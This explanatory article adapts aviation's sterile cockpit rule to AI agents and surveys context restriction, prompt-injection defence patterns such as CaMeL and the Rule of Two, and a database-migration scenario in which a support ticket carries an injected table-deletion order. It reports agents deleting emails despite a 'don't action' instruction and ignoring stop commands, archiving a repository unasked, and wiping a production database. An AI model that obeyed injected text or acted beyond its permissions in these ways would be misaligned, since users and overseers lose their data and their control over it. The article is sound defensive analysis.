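# Limiting extraneous inputs to AI agents during critical phases of a task

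## The aviation rule and what an AI agent takes in

The sterile cockpit rule is a United States aviation regulation, in force since 1981, that bars airline pilots from non-essential duties, activities and conversation during taxi, takeoff, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Some of those steps can do serious damage or are hard to undo, such as deleting stored files or releasing software to customers. A similar rule for agents would keep off-task conversation, instructions and documents out of the agent's input during the risky steps, and could let them back in afterwards. Whether this would reduce agents' errors is an open question.

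### Flight 212 and the rule of 1981

On the morning of 11 September 1974, Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 flew into the ground in patchy fog, 3.3 miles short of the runway at Charlotte, North Carolina. Of the 82 people aboard, 71 died in the crash or within a week of it, and one more died 29 days later. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, found no fault in the aircraft or the ground equipment that could explain the crash.

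NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1975) describes the flight's last minutes almost second by second. The two pilots had chatted on and off through the descent. Less than two minutes before impact, they began to discuss whether a tower they could see belonged to the Carowinds amusement park, and they exchanged 12 remarks in 35 seconds. In that time the aircraft sank through 1,800 feet, the altitude it should have held until it crossed the last navigation fix before the runway. The fix was still 1.5 nautical miles ahead when the discussion ended. An alarm had meanwhile sounded to warn that the ground was within 1,000 feet, but the crew did not heed it. The aircraft crossed the fix 450 feet too low, and the captain made none of the three altitude callouts required from there on.

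The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's lack of altitude awareness, owing to "poor cockpit discipline". It described the conversation as both a distraction and a symptom of a lax atmosphere. A ban on chatter removes the distraction but may not make the crew less lax. The NTSB also offered a more exact account of the error, which it expressly called speculation. The captain had given the crossing altitude as 1,800 feet, a height above sea level, while the main altimeters showed height above the airfield. When the first officer turned back to his instruments after the tower discussion, he may still have had that figure in mind and misread 670 feet as 1,670.

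Flight 212 was one of several such accidents. In October 1974 the NTSB cited five earlier approach accidents when it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to raise professional standards among pilots. In September 1978 a Pacific Southwest Airlines jet collided with a small Cessna near San Diego, killing 144 people. *Proficient Pilot*, a column from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), says the recorder had again picked up a lot of extraneous talk just before the accident, though other factors were also responsible.

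The FAA's *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981) cites both accidents in justifying the new regulation, along with 475 incident reports, filed between July 1976 and March 1980, in which distraction was counted as the reason for the error. This evidence was suggestive but not conclusive, because the NTSB had written that the San Diego conversation was "not causal", even if it pointed to a danger, and reports selected for distraction cannot show how much less often undistracted crews make errors. Separate evidence addresses whether the rule has since reduced errors among people.

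eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties* gives the current text of section 121.542 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. During a critical phase of flight, an airline may not require, and a flight crew member may not perform, any duty that is not required for the safe operation of the aircraft, such as ordering galley supplies, confirming passengers' connections, pointing out sights or filling out payroll records. Crew members also may not engage in, and the pilot in command may not permit, any activity that could distract a crew member or interfere with the work, such as eating meals, holding non-essential conversations or reading publications unrelated to the flight. Critical phases are all ground operations involving taxi, takeoff and landing, and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. A later paragraph, absent from the 1981 text, restricts the use of personal phones and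 laptops at the crew's stations during all flight time, not only critical phases.

The 10,000-foot boundary was a compromise. The FAA first proposed treating every phase except cruise as critical, but operators of short flights objected that their crews would almost always be under restrictions. Another objector argued that conversation can keep pilots alert. The FAA saw "considerable merit" in this argument and shortened the restricted period partly for that reason. Cabin crew may report a serious illness to the cockpit at any time, but not a broken coffee maker during the restricted period. For cases in between, the FAA relied on training and good judgment.

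The FAA described critical phases as those in which the crew is busiest, with many complex tasks to complete in a short time. This part of its reasoning does not carry over easily to AI agents, because a language model is not busy in this sense. It produces its next step only after reading its input, however long that takes. For an agent, it makes more sense to define a critical phase as a series of steps in which an error would be harmful or hard to undo.

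### How the harness builds the context

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a harness, which is software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its state. The model's context is all the text it receives at one step, including instructions, conversation, tool results and its own earlier output. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

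*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such loop, that of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness places a long preamble before the user's request. It contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the developer and the user, and the folder in which the agent is working. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its output to the end of the context, and sends the whole context to the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of these cycles.

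UT Austin's slides *Coding agent fundamentals* show the same division of labour, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude Fable 5 as the model. The model outputs a request for a test run, the harness checks the request against its policy and passes it to the operating system, and a line reporting 2 failed and 14 passed tests is added to the context. Nothing changes on disk until the harness acts. This matters for any proposed restriction because the harness controls both what reaches the model and what the model's output can do.

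In Codex, the context mostly grows. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one so that the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on that part. The harness usually makes even corrections by adding text. Bolin explains that if the working folder changes mid-conversation, the harness appends a message naming the new folder and leaves the earlier message in place. The model therefore receives both an outdated statement and a current one, and has to act on the right one. The context stops growing only when it nears the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call. The harness then replaces the long history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, so that the agent can continue.

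### What gets in without being needed

Pertinent input is whatever the agent needs to act correctly in the current phase. Extraneous input is anything else that is in the context or arrives during the phase. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and a workable test of pertinence needs separate treatment, but the main sources of extraneous input are easy to find.

Suppose an agent is about to replace a company's live customer database, and the user asks an idle question about a holiday or thinks aloud about next month's project. This is side conversation, and in a loop like Codex's, it stays in the history after the agent replies. The user may also add an off-task instruction, such as a request to tidy up some documentation. Both messages are interruptions, meaning messages or events that reach the agent partway through a task. Other off-task instructions are present from the start.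 Codex gathers the user's standing instructions from several sources, and some may concern different work.

Tools add more text to the context. An agent that opens a file to check one setting may receive the whole file, including old comments and abandoned to-do notes, and all of it stays in the context long after the agent has used the line it needed. Tool descriptions also take up room, even if the agent never calls the tools. Bolin's sample prompt for a coding agent includes a tool for fetching weather alerts for a US state. Anthropic counts bloated tool sets among the most common failures it sees, especially when two tools overlap so much that a human engineer could not say which to use.

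The agent also produces some of the surplus input itself. The harness feeds the model's earlier reasoning and tool calls back to it at the next step, so the model's input when it acts can still include a wrong guess from twenty steps back or a plan that the agent has since dropped.

A model can mistake one kind of text for another even when no attacker is involved. The developer ericmjl reports on his own site that he asked Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, how to archive a code repository, phrasing the question as casually as he would for a search engine. The agent treated the question as an instruction and archived one of his repositories. This is a single anecdote, and not quite a case of extraneous input, since the question was the task. A rule against off-task material would not have helped him.

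Prompt injection is a hostile form of extraneous input. An attacker places text in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares the weakness to that of the old telephone network, where control signals travelled on the same line as voices and a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. The telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which language models don't have. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (covered in December 2025 by Mitchell in *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches*), traces the problem to developers who join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt and then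 rely on a boundary between the two that current models don't enforce. Codex attaches roles to messages, from system down to assistant, to indicate how much weight the model should give each one, but this is weaker protection than an enforced boundary.

Accidental and hostile inputs should be measured separately. Any harm from a stray remark about a holiday happens by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the words that work best and can change them when a defence appears. Hostile text can also appear inside relevant material. If the agent has to read an email to do its job, a relevance filter will let the email through along with the sentence injected into it. The sterile cockpit rule offers little guidance on hostile input because it was written for distractions that weren't meant to cause harm, such as galley orders and small talk.

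### Keeping input out and taking it away

A harness can restrict what an agent takes in by keeping new input out, for instance by queuing the user's messages until the critical phase is over, or by removing material already in the context. Anthropic describes several removal techniques. The lightest is clearing old tool results from the history, and compaction goes further. A subagent, a separate model run that gets its own limited context and returns only a result, combines both kinds of restriction, because it starts without most of the history and later messages to the main agent need not reach it.

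Aviation can only keep new inputs out. A captain can forbid further talk about the tower but can't delete the earlier talk from the first officer's memory, and the NTSB speculated that a figure left over from a minute earlier contributed to the accident. Earlier inputs can be removed from an agent's context, but this has drawbacks. According to Bolin, changing the list of tools mid-conversation prevents the provider from reusing its earlier computation, and editing the old history has the same effect. Removal can also take away something the agent turns out to need.

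An experiment could test whether restricting input during a critical phase lowers the error rate, compared with the same task unrestricted. The model, the harness and the task must be the same in both conditions, and the experimenter must define the critical phase in advance. If *p*₀ is the share of unrestricted runs in which the agent errs during that phase, and *p*₁ is the share of restricted runs, the rule helps if *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀, and the difference measures how much. A third condition, which restricts input from the first step to the last, would show whether the timing of the restriction matters. If restricting input throughout works just as well and has no greater drawbacks, the comparison with takeoff and landing adds nothing, and the useful rule is to keep the context clean at all times.

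The choice of test cases could easily decide the result of a trial. If the harness holds back only jokes and holiday plans, the restriction will look harmless. In real use, a held message may contain a warning that the agent has opened the wrong database. A fair trial has to include such messages and count the errors caused by withholding them. No one appears to have published a trial of a phase-limited rule on agents, so the evidence has to come from people, from models given irrelevant text, and from agents whose developers cut the context for other reasons.

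There are three main views on whether to restrict an agent's inputs, and Anthropic's guide gives some support to each. Some people favour restriction because they think extra text makes errors more likely. They want the agent to work from the smallest context that suffices, especially when a mistake would be serious. Others would leave inputs open for safety, arguing that nobody can reliably predict what the agent will need and that a missing fact can do more damage than a distracting one. A third group would leave inputs open because they expect better models to pick out what matters unaided, which would make a special rule unnecessary.

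## The case for restricting what the agent sees

A language model computes each step from all the text in its context, so it can't skip a passage as a person can, although it may give the passage very little weight. Anthropic attributes this to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, in which every token (a word or part of a word) can attend to every other. A context of *n* tokens contains *n*² such pairs, so ten times as much text means a hundred times as many pairs. Anthropic says this stretches the model's attention thin, and compares attention to a budget that each new token draws down. It advises developers to look for the smallest set of tokens that makes the desired outcome likely.

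The arithmetic shows that stray text can affect an action, but only experiments can show how often it does and whether the effect is harmful. Anthropic describes a gradual loss of precision in long contexts, not a sudden failure.

If a developer leaves stray text in and tells the model to ignore it, the model may not comply, because the instruction is only more text in the same context. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, treats instructions alone as a weak defense. Filters that search for hostile text are also unreliable. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. This argument is much weaker for accidental input, where removing 95% of stray remarks would be a good result.

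If the harness keeps a sentence out of the context, that sentence cannot influence the step, however persuasive it is. Instructions to the model don't offer the same certainty, because they depend on the model's judgment. But the harness must control every route into the context. An agent that can open the ticket system, for example, can fetch a ticket that the harness held back. OpenAI warns that a harness provides no isolation by itself, because isolation depends on where the agent runs and on the controls around it.

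Most people who make this case want restrictions throughout a task, either to improve performance or to stop attackers. *Crew Resource Management for AI Pairing* (Schwab, 2026) comes closest to proposing an aviation rule. It asks developers to talk to coding agents as pilots talk to each other. The developer states the phase of work and who decides, the agent reads the instruction back, and the developer checks the readback before the agent makes one limited change. The agent must then show evidence that the change is complete. Schwab recommends this for risky work such as data migrations but offers no measurements. His procedure is based on crew resource management, aviation's training in how crews divide tasks and check each other, and it does not withhold any input. No one appears to have proposed the sterile cockpit rule for agents by name. Announcing the phase, as Schwab recommends,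 would still be useful for such a rule, because the harness has to know when the critical phase begins.

### How the restricting designs work

The most thorough design hands the critical phase to a subagent with a fresh context. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that does this for every piece of work, critical or not. A manager model keeps a written record of the task's requirements, the existing files and the facts the agents have established. The manager cannot use the computer. It writes a contract for one subtask, with a goal, tests for completion, limits and the relevant earlier findings.

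An executor model then does the work. It receives the original task, the current record, the contract and only the earlier audit reports that the contract cites. When it finishes, the harness keeps the executor's short report and discards the rest of its history. An auditor model, also with a fresh context, inspects the result using read-only tools. The manager marks an item as complete only if the auditor found evidence for it, regardless of the executor's report. The manager can then issue another contract, declare the task done or blocked, or ask the user for information or permission. Ma and colleagues report large gains from the whole arrangement, but the fresh context is only one of several changes.

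A phase-limited version would be simpler. The main agent would work in its ordinary context up to the critical phase, then write a contract and start an executor. Developers already do something similar by hand. HumanLayer's *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* suggests having the agent write its progress to a file and then starting again with an empty context. In both cases, the result depends on the quality of the handover. If the contract contains a wrong figure, the executor won't have the history that might have exposed it.

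Removing tools from an agent's list takes their descriptions out of the context and limits what the agent can do. In LongHorizon-Harness, an executor gets either tools for clicking and typing on a screen or tools for running commands and editing files, depending on the subtask. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model commits in advance to the tools it needs and the software disables the others. If the harness leaves the descriptions in place and only refuses the calls, it restricts the agent's actions without reducing its input.

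An agent limited to a few actions is not necessarily safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only search for files and move them. Hostile text could still cause it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The harness can hold the user's messages while the agent works. LangChain, which makes software for building and running agents, uses the term "double texting" for when a user sends a second message before the agent has finished with the first. By default, its deployment platform queues the new message and lets the current run finish. Developers can instead have the platform reject the new message with an error, or interrupt the current run and start on the new message. LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent* describes a fourth option, which interrupts the run and deletes its record so that nobody can restart it. Deleting the record does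 not undo what the agent has already done to outside systems.

LangChain's queue holds messages for a whole run, which may include many harmless steps. To limit it to the critical phase, a developer would have to mark where that phase starts and ends, and release the held messages when it ends. The queue also covers only messages that come from outside, not text that the agent fetches for itself.

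An agent can commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss. The agent plans two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address, with the body left blank. The harness then carries out the plan. Hostile text in a calendar entry can corrupt the body of the email, but it cannot change the address or add a third call.

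The design suits tasks whose steps are predictable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little from it, because incoming mail should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. They expect more trouble when the right command depends on the result of the previous one. Their example is an agent that answers questions from a database. If the query results are hidden from the model, it can no longer check whether it has enough data to answer.

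An agent with restricted inputs can still receive urgent information. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model keeps the main agent's context small by writing it a short brief, based on stored notes and the latest steps. Another model monitors for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or misuse of tools, and can interrupt the main agent at any moment.

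### Keeping untrusted text away from consequential actions

Security researchers have developed these ideas furthest, because they assume that somebody will deliberately put the worst possible text in front of the agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest of their rules. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
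- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with a fresh context or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's private mail. A developer can stop the attack by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, denying it access to private data, or having a person check each draft before it is sent.

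The rule thus keeps an agent that reads untrusted text from having both sensitive access and the power to act. It allows some changes partway through a session. For example, an agent might browse the web without access to private data, then switch irreversibly to a mode where it can access internal systems but can't communicate outside. This resembles a critical phase, but the web text may still be in the context after the switch, and the protection comes from the agent being unable to send anything out. Meta also says that the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes, which a sterile cockpit rule is mainly meant to prevent.

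Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The sterile cockpit rule works in the other order, restricting input because a dangerous step is coming. Both keep dangerous input and dangerous steps apart, but a developer following this principle could let the agent read anything, provided that it then took no consequential action.

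Their paper describes six patterns, each of which gives up some flexibility for protection. In the *action-selector* pattern, the model responds to a request by picking an action from a fixed set, and it never sees the action's results. *Plan-then-execute* uses the fixed plan described above, and in *code-then-execute* the model writes the plan as a computer program. *Map-reduce* gives each untrusted document to a separate model that may return only something harmless, such as yes or no. A malicious file can still cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system treats other files.

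*Context-minimization* is the pattern closest to removing input for one part of a task. Suppose a customer asks a sales chatbot for a quote on a car and adds text meant to get a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The harness then deletes the customer's message, which is no longer needed, so that it can't influence the price when the model writes its reply from the query results.

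The remaining pattern, *dual LLM*, comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, for example, ordinary software stores the address under a label. The privileged model can then address a message with the label, without seeing the email address itself.

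CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses a weakness in this arrangement. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a document. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan doesn't change, but the document goes to the attacker.

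In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. If the program takes an address from an email, the interpreter tags both the email and the address as untrusted. Before the program sends a message, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for the rest. Like the dual LLM pattern, CaMeL separates the choice of actions from untrusted text, but it also controls which values may go into which actions. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, which worries Willison. He also worries that users will see so many approval requests that they start to accept them all.

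### Five inputs during a database migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new table. The agent will run a script that copies the records in batches, compare the number of rows in the two tables and then switch the company's website to the new one. The critical phase runs from the first batch until the website has switched. During that time, five inputs turn up:

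- The user asks in the chat when the office closes for the holidays.
- The script contains an old comment: "TODO: skip customers with no email address." It dates from a system that required an address, and following it now would leave customers out.
- A support ticket lists records that failed to copy in a rehearsal, which the agent needs to know. An attacker has added a line telling the agent to drop, meaning delete, the customer table.
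- A monitoring system sends an alert that the replica is lagging. The replica is a second copy of the database that follows the main one, and if the agent keeps copying at full speed, anything that reads from the replica will get outdated records.
- The user writes "stop".

The table applies when the question, the alert and "stop" arrive as messages, and the agent reads the script and the ticket through its tools.

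| Design | Holiday question | Old TODO comment | Ticket | Replica alert | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh subagent | Stays out | Gets in with the script | Gets in if the subagent opens it | Stays out unless the harness forwards it | Stays out unless the harness forwards it |
| Shorter tool list | Gets in | Gets in with the script | Stays out if no tool opens tickets | Gets in | Gets in |
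| Queued messages | Waits | Gets in with the script | Gets in | Waits | Waits |
| Fixed plan | Adds no step | Can shape the plan if the agent reads the script first | Adds no step, but can change values | Has no effect unless the plan includes a check | Has no effect unless the harness can halt the plan |
| Rule of Two, without untrusted input | Gets in | Gets in | Stays out | Gets in | Gets in |
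| CaMeL | Has no effect on the program | Reaches only the quarantined model | Reaches only the quarantined model | Has no effect unless the program includes a check | Has no effect unless the harness can halt the program |

The holiday question is easy to hold back and can wait without harm. The old comment is harder to hold back because it is in a file the agent has reason to open. A fixed plan may even make matters worse, because an agent that reads the script while planning can build the mistake into the plan and then carry it out. The Rule of Two doesn't help either, since a trusted colleague wrote the comment. CaMeL keeps the comment away from the privileged model, but the quarantined model could still return an incomplete list of customers.

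In the ticket example, the agent's safety depends largely on how broad its remaining tools are. An agent that can run any database command can delete a table, even if that is the only tool it has. A fixed plan offers little protection if one of its steps is "run a database command" and the ticket can influence the command. The company could also give the agent a database account that cannot delete tables, which would block the deletion whatever the agent had read. This fits OpenAI's recommendation to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For this danger, limiting permissions is more dependable than cleaning the context.

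Several of the designs lose the replica alert, although it should change what the agent does. The developer can solve this by having the harness measure the lag and pause the copying when the lag exceeds a set limit, so the model never has to read the alert. A monitor like the one in COMPASS could handle a wider range of warnings, but it would have to correctly identify which ones justify an interruption.

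"Stop" is the most serious message to lose. Under LangChain's default setting, it would wait until the run ended, after the agent had completed the migration. But the harness can act on it without passing it to the model. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and withdrawing its authority are separate operations. Ending the agent's run may leave another service with a valid access token, and cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. In the migration, the harness would have to halt the agent, cancel its database access and make sure that no copying job was still running. Ideally, it would do this between batches, so that none was left half-written.

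The designs work best in combination. Before the critical phase, a quarantined model could read the ticket and return only record numbers, which the harness would check against the customer table. A fresh subagent would then receive a contract and three narrow tools: one to copy a batch, one to compare the row counts and one to switch the website. The copying tool would run the script without showing the subagent its text. Meanwhile, the harness would hold the chat messages, watch the replica and halt the task on the command "stop". None of the five texts would enter the subagent's context, yet the system would still respond to the failed records, the lag and the order to stop. However, the developer would need to have anticipated replica lag, because the harness would queue any unforeseen warning along with the holiday question.

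## The cases for leaving inputs open

Many critics of restriction fear that a queue that holds back a question about holidays would also hold back an unforeseen warning. They think missing information puts an agent in more danger than distraction does. Other critics accept that stray text can mislead a model, but would rather train the model to cope with it or check the model's actions before they take effect.

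### What a partial view leaves out

In June 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued for giving agents full information. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argues against systems in which a main agent divides a task among subagents and combines their results. In its example, a main agent asked to build a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird assigns one subagent a moving background with green pipes and another the bird. The background comes out looking like Super Mario Bros., and the bird moves nothing like the one in the game. The main agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

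Yan doesn't think a copy of the original request would solve this. In real use, the user explains the task over a long conversation, and the main agent reads files and runs tools before it divides the work. Any of those details may change what a subtask means, so he would give each subagent the full record of what earlier agents did. Even then, two subagents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may clash in style. Yan argues more generally that actions carry implicit decisions, which other agents may contradict if they can't see them. An agent that draws a background, for example, has chosen a visual style even if it never writes the choice down.

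He therefore prefers a single agent that does the whole task in one continuous context. "Ideally, every action would just see everything else," he writes, though he accepts that context windows are limited. For very long tasks, he suggests having a separate model compact the context, which he says is hard to get right. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares the loss of information between agents to the "telephone game", in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line.

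The argument applies directly to handing a critical phase to a fresh subagent. Suppose that, while preparing the database migration, the main agent learns that a nightly job rewrites the customer table at 2 a.m., so it chooses large batches to finish the copying before then. Its contract for the subagent gives the batch size but not the reason. When the replica starts to lag, the subagent halves the batch size, which seems careful, and the copying is still running at 2 a.m. The main agent left out the nightly job because it didn't foresee that the subagent would need to know about it.

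Yan describes a real failure of this kind. In 2024, many coding agents had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description and made the wrong edit. By mid-2025, agents more commonly used one model to both decide on the edit and make it. Missing context was probably not the only cause of the errors, since the small models were also weaker.

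Supporters of restriction can answer that most of this concerns material already in the agent's history. A harness that only queues new messages doesn't create a second agent or hide earlier decisions. Yan's argument is therefore a strong objection to fresh subagents but a much weaker one to holding an off-task question for a few minutes. In long tasks, no agent gets the full context. Compaction can cut the history just before a dangerous step, whereas a planned handover before the critical phase lets someone check what the agent will know.

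Cognition has since narrowed its own position. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent systems now work well, provided only one agent makes changes and the others advise it. A second agent, Devin Review, inspects the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of code changes). About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes.

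Cognition found that this works best when the reviewer starts without any of the coder's context. According to Yan, the reviewer then has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it may question a bad instruction that the coder accepted from the user. It also skips the files, commands and abandoned approaches that the coder has accumulated over hours of work, and Yan thinks a model notices subtle problems more easily in a shorter context. He calls this material "extraneous context", and it is similar to what advocates of a sterile cockpit rule want to limit. But the figures are Cognition's own, about its own product, and Yan gives no bug count for a reviewer that shared the coder's context.

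The agent that writes the code still gets everything. It needs to know what the user wants so that it can judge which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Otherwise, it may disobey the user or do work outside the task. When one model asks a stronger one for advice, Cognition passes on the full context, because a selection might leave out what the adviser needs. Cognition's newer system, in which a manager agent directs several child agents, ran into the problems that Yan had described a year earlier. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and assumed that child agents had information they hadn't been given. Cognition (2026) also predicted in January that coding agents would do much better if they could see the record of how earlier code was written.

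In Cognition's experience, an agent doing a task should have plenty of context, but an agent checking that work can do better with little. This is some evidence against a sterile cockpit rule, which limits inputs to the agent doing the task.

### Corrections during a critical phase

The need for human oversight is a stronger argument against briefly queuing new messages than the case for full history is. If a user notices that the agent has opened the wrong database, a warning is very useful before the deletion and almost useless afterwards. A rule that holds messages during critical phases therefore delays them when they are most useful. A filter that lets through only messages with alarm words would still miss some corrections, because a question like "Isn't that the old table?" doesn't look urgent. Aviation has had a similar problem with cabin crews who withheld warnings from the pilots.

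An incident in February 2026 shows how badly oversight can fail, although it doesn't clearly favor either side. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. Her instructions, quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), were to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her larger, real inbox. In the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and ran to the computer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that she repeatedly told the agent to stop, and that she said it had lost her instruction during compaction.

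The lost instruction supports leaving inputs open, because compaction removed a sentence that was relevant to every later step and the agent continued without it. But Yue's commands to stop had no effect, so being able to message the agent did not give her control over it. In a loop like Codex's, the model receives no new input while a tool call is running, and a "stop" message works only if the model complies after reading it.

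Advocates of restriction can again have the harness act on "stop" directly, as in the migration, but the model has to read a correction such as "Use the March table, not the April one" because the harness can't act on it. The harness could instead pause the agent at the next safe point whenever the user sends a message, and let a person or a separate model decide whether to pass the message on. Even idle remarks would then delay the task. A pause can also do harm if the agent has switched only half of the company's servers to the new table.

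### Training the model to cope

If a model can reliably ignore stray text, the harness doesn't need to withhold anything, so there is no risk of an overcautious filter blocking a warning. Developers can work towards this by training the model on messy inputs. The idea comes from robotics, where engineers vary the friction, lighting and sensor noise in a simulation so that real conditions differ less from those the robot was trained on.

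In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to agents that use tools. They first measured the problem by taking 199 short tasks, each with a known correct tool call, and altering them in 22 ways, each drawn from a fault that developers had reported or from published research. They then tested 21 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The only closed model was OpenAI's o4-mini.

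Only some of the alterations resemble extraneous input:

| What changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy | Is it extraneous input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Typos in the request, reworded tool descriptions | Under 5 percentage points | No, the agent needs this text |
| Number of tools | A second tool with the same name as the right one, or similar tools that don't fit the task | 10 to 20 points | Yes, more or less |
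| Labels on tools | A rival tool whose name suggests that it is cheap or fast | About 40 points | Partly, but the main fault is misleading information about a choice the agent has to make |
| Tool results | The first call returns a timeout or a login error | About 30 points | No, the agent needs to know that the call failed |

Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary clutter in a task about a gene mutation, where they added four unneeded tools, two dealing with mutations and two with collectable items in a game. None of the 22 alterations adds side conversation or an off-task instruction, so the largest losses in the table are little evidence of what a sterile cockpit rule would prevent.

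Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family using a public recipe called ToolRL. The model makes several attempts at each task and earns a score for choosing the right tool and filling in the right values. Training then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. They replaced ToolRL's clean examples, about 4,000 in all, with altered ones and changed nothing else. They left tool failures out of the training data to see whether any benefit would carry over to them.

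On the unaltered tasks, the new model and the ToolRL model both scored about 64%. On the altered tasks, the new model scored 46.3% and the ToolRL model 40.4%. The loss from misleading labels fell from 45.0 to 33.1 points, and the loss from tool failures fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though the model had never trained on them. But the loss from added tools did not improve, at 14.3 points for the ToolRL model and 14.7 for the new one.

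So the training failed on the alteration closest to extraneous input. Zhou and colleagues suggest that model capacity is the limit, and larger models did tend to lose less. Among Qwen's general models, the loss from added tools was 17.1 points at 8 billion parameters and 10.4 at 32 billion, though each figure is uncertain by about 7 points. One other model with 32 billion parameters showed no measurable loss. The result is weak evidence about a current agent on a long task, because all the tasks were single requests and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of those tested.

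As a side effect, the training also made the model less likely to give up after a failed tool call. Its total failures on these tasks fell from 808 to 702, but failures involving a wrong call rose from 428 to about 460. Persistence does little harm when the task is to look up the capital of Brazil, but it is riskier in a critical phase such as a payment or a deletion, because a call that timed out may have gone through.

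Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source, typically with the developer's first, the user's next and text from tools last. They train it on examples in which these conflict, to teach it to treat text from tools as information and not as orders. If a web page contains an order to forward the user's mail, for instance, they reward the model for summarizing the page without forwarding anything. Codex attaches roles to messages, which give a model the labels it needs to rank them.

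In the migration, such a ranking would help with the support ticket, because the attacker's line about deleting the customer table arrives through a tool. It should also help with the old TODO comment. The replica alert is harder, since it may also arrive through a tool but should change what the agent does. The model has to respond to the replica's lag without treating every sentence in a tool result as a command. Because the ranking sorts text by trust rather than relevance, it does nothing about irrelevant text from trusted sources, such as the holiday question, which comes from the user and so has high authority.

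Those who favor restriction reply that training only makes errors less frequent. A model that ignores stray text 99 times out of 100 may be good enough to draft emails but not to delete customer records. They can also use a well-trained model and still hold back the holiday question. But as models become more robust, holding it back prevents fewer errors, while the risk of holding back something important remains.

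### Checking the action

A developer can also leave the agent's inputs open and control what its actions can do. A company's loss of its database in April 2026 shows why many people would start with this approach.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their businesses. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers cannot operate without it. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database on April 24, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

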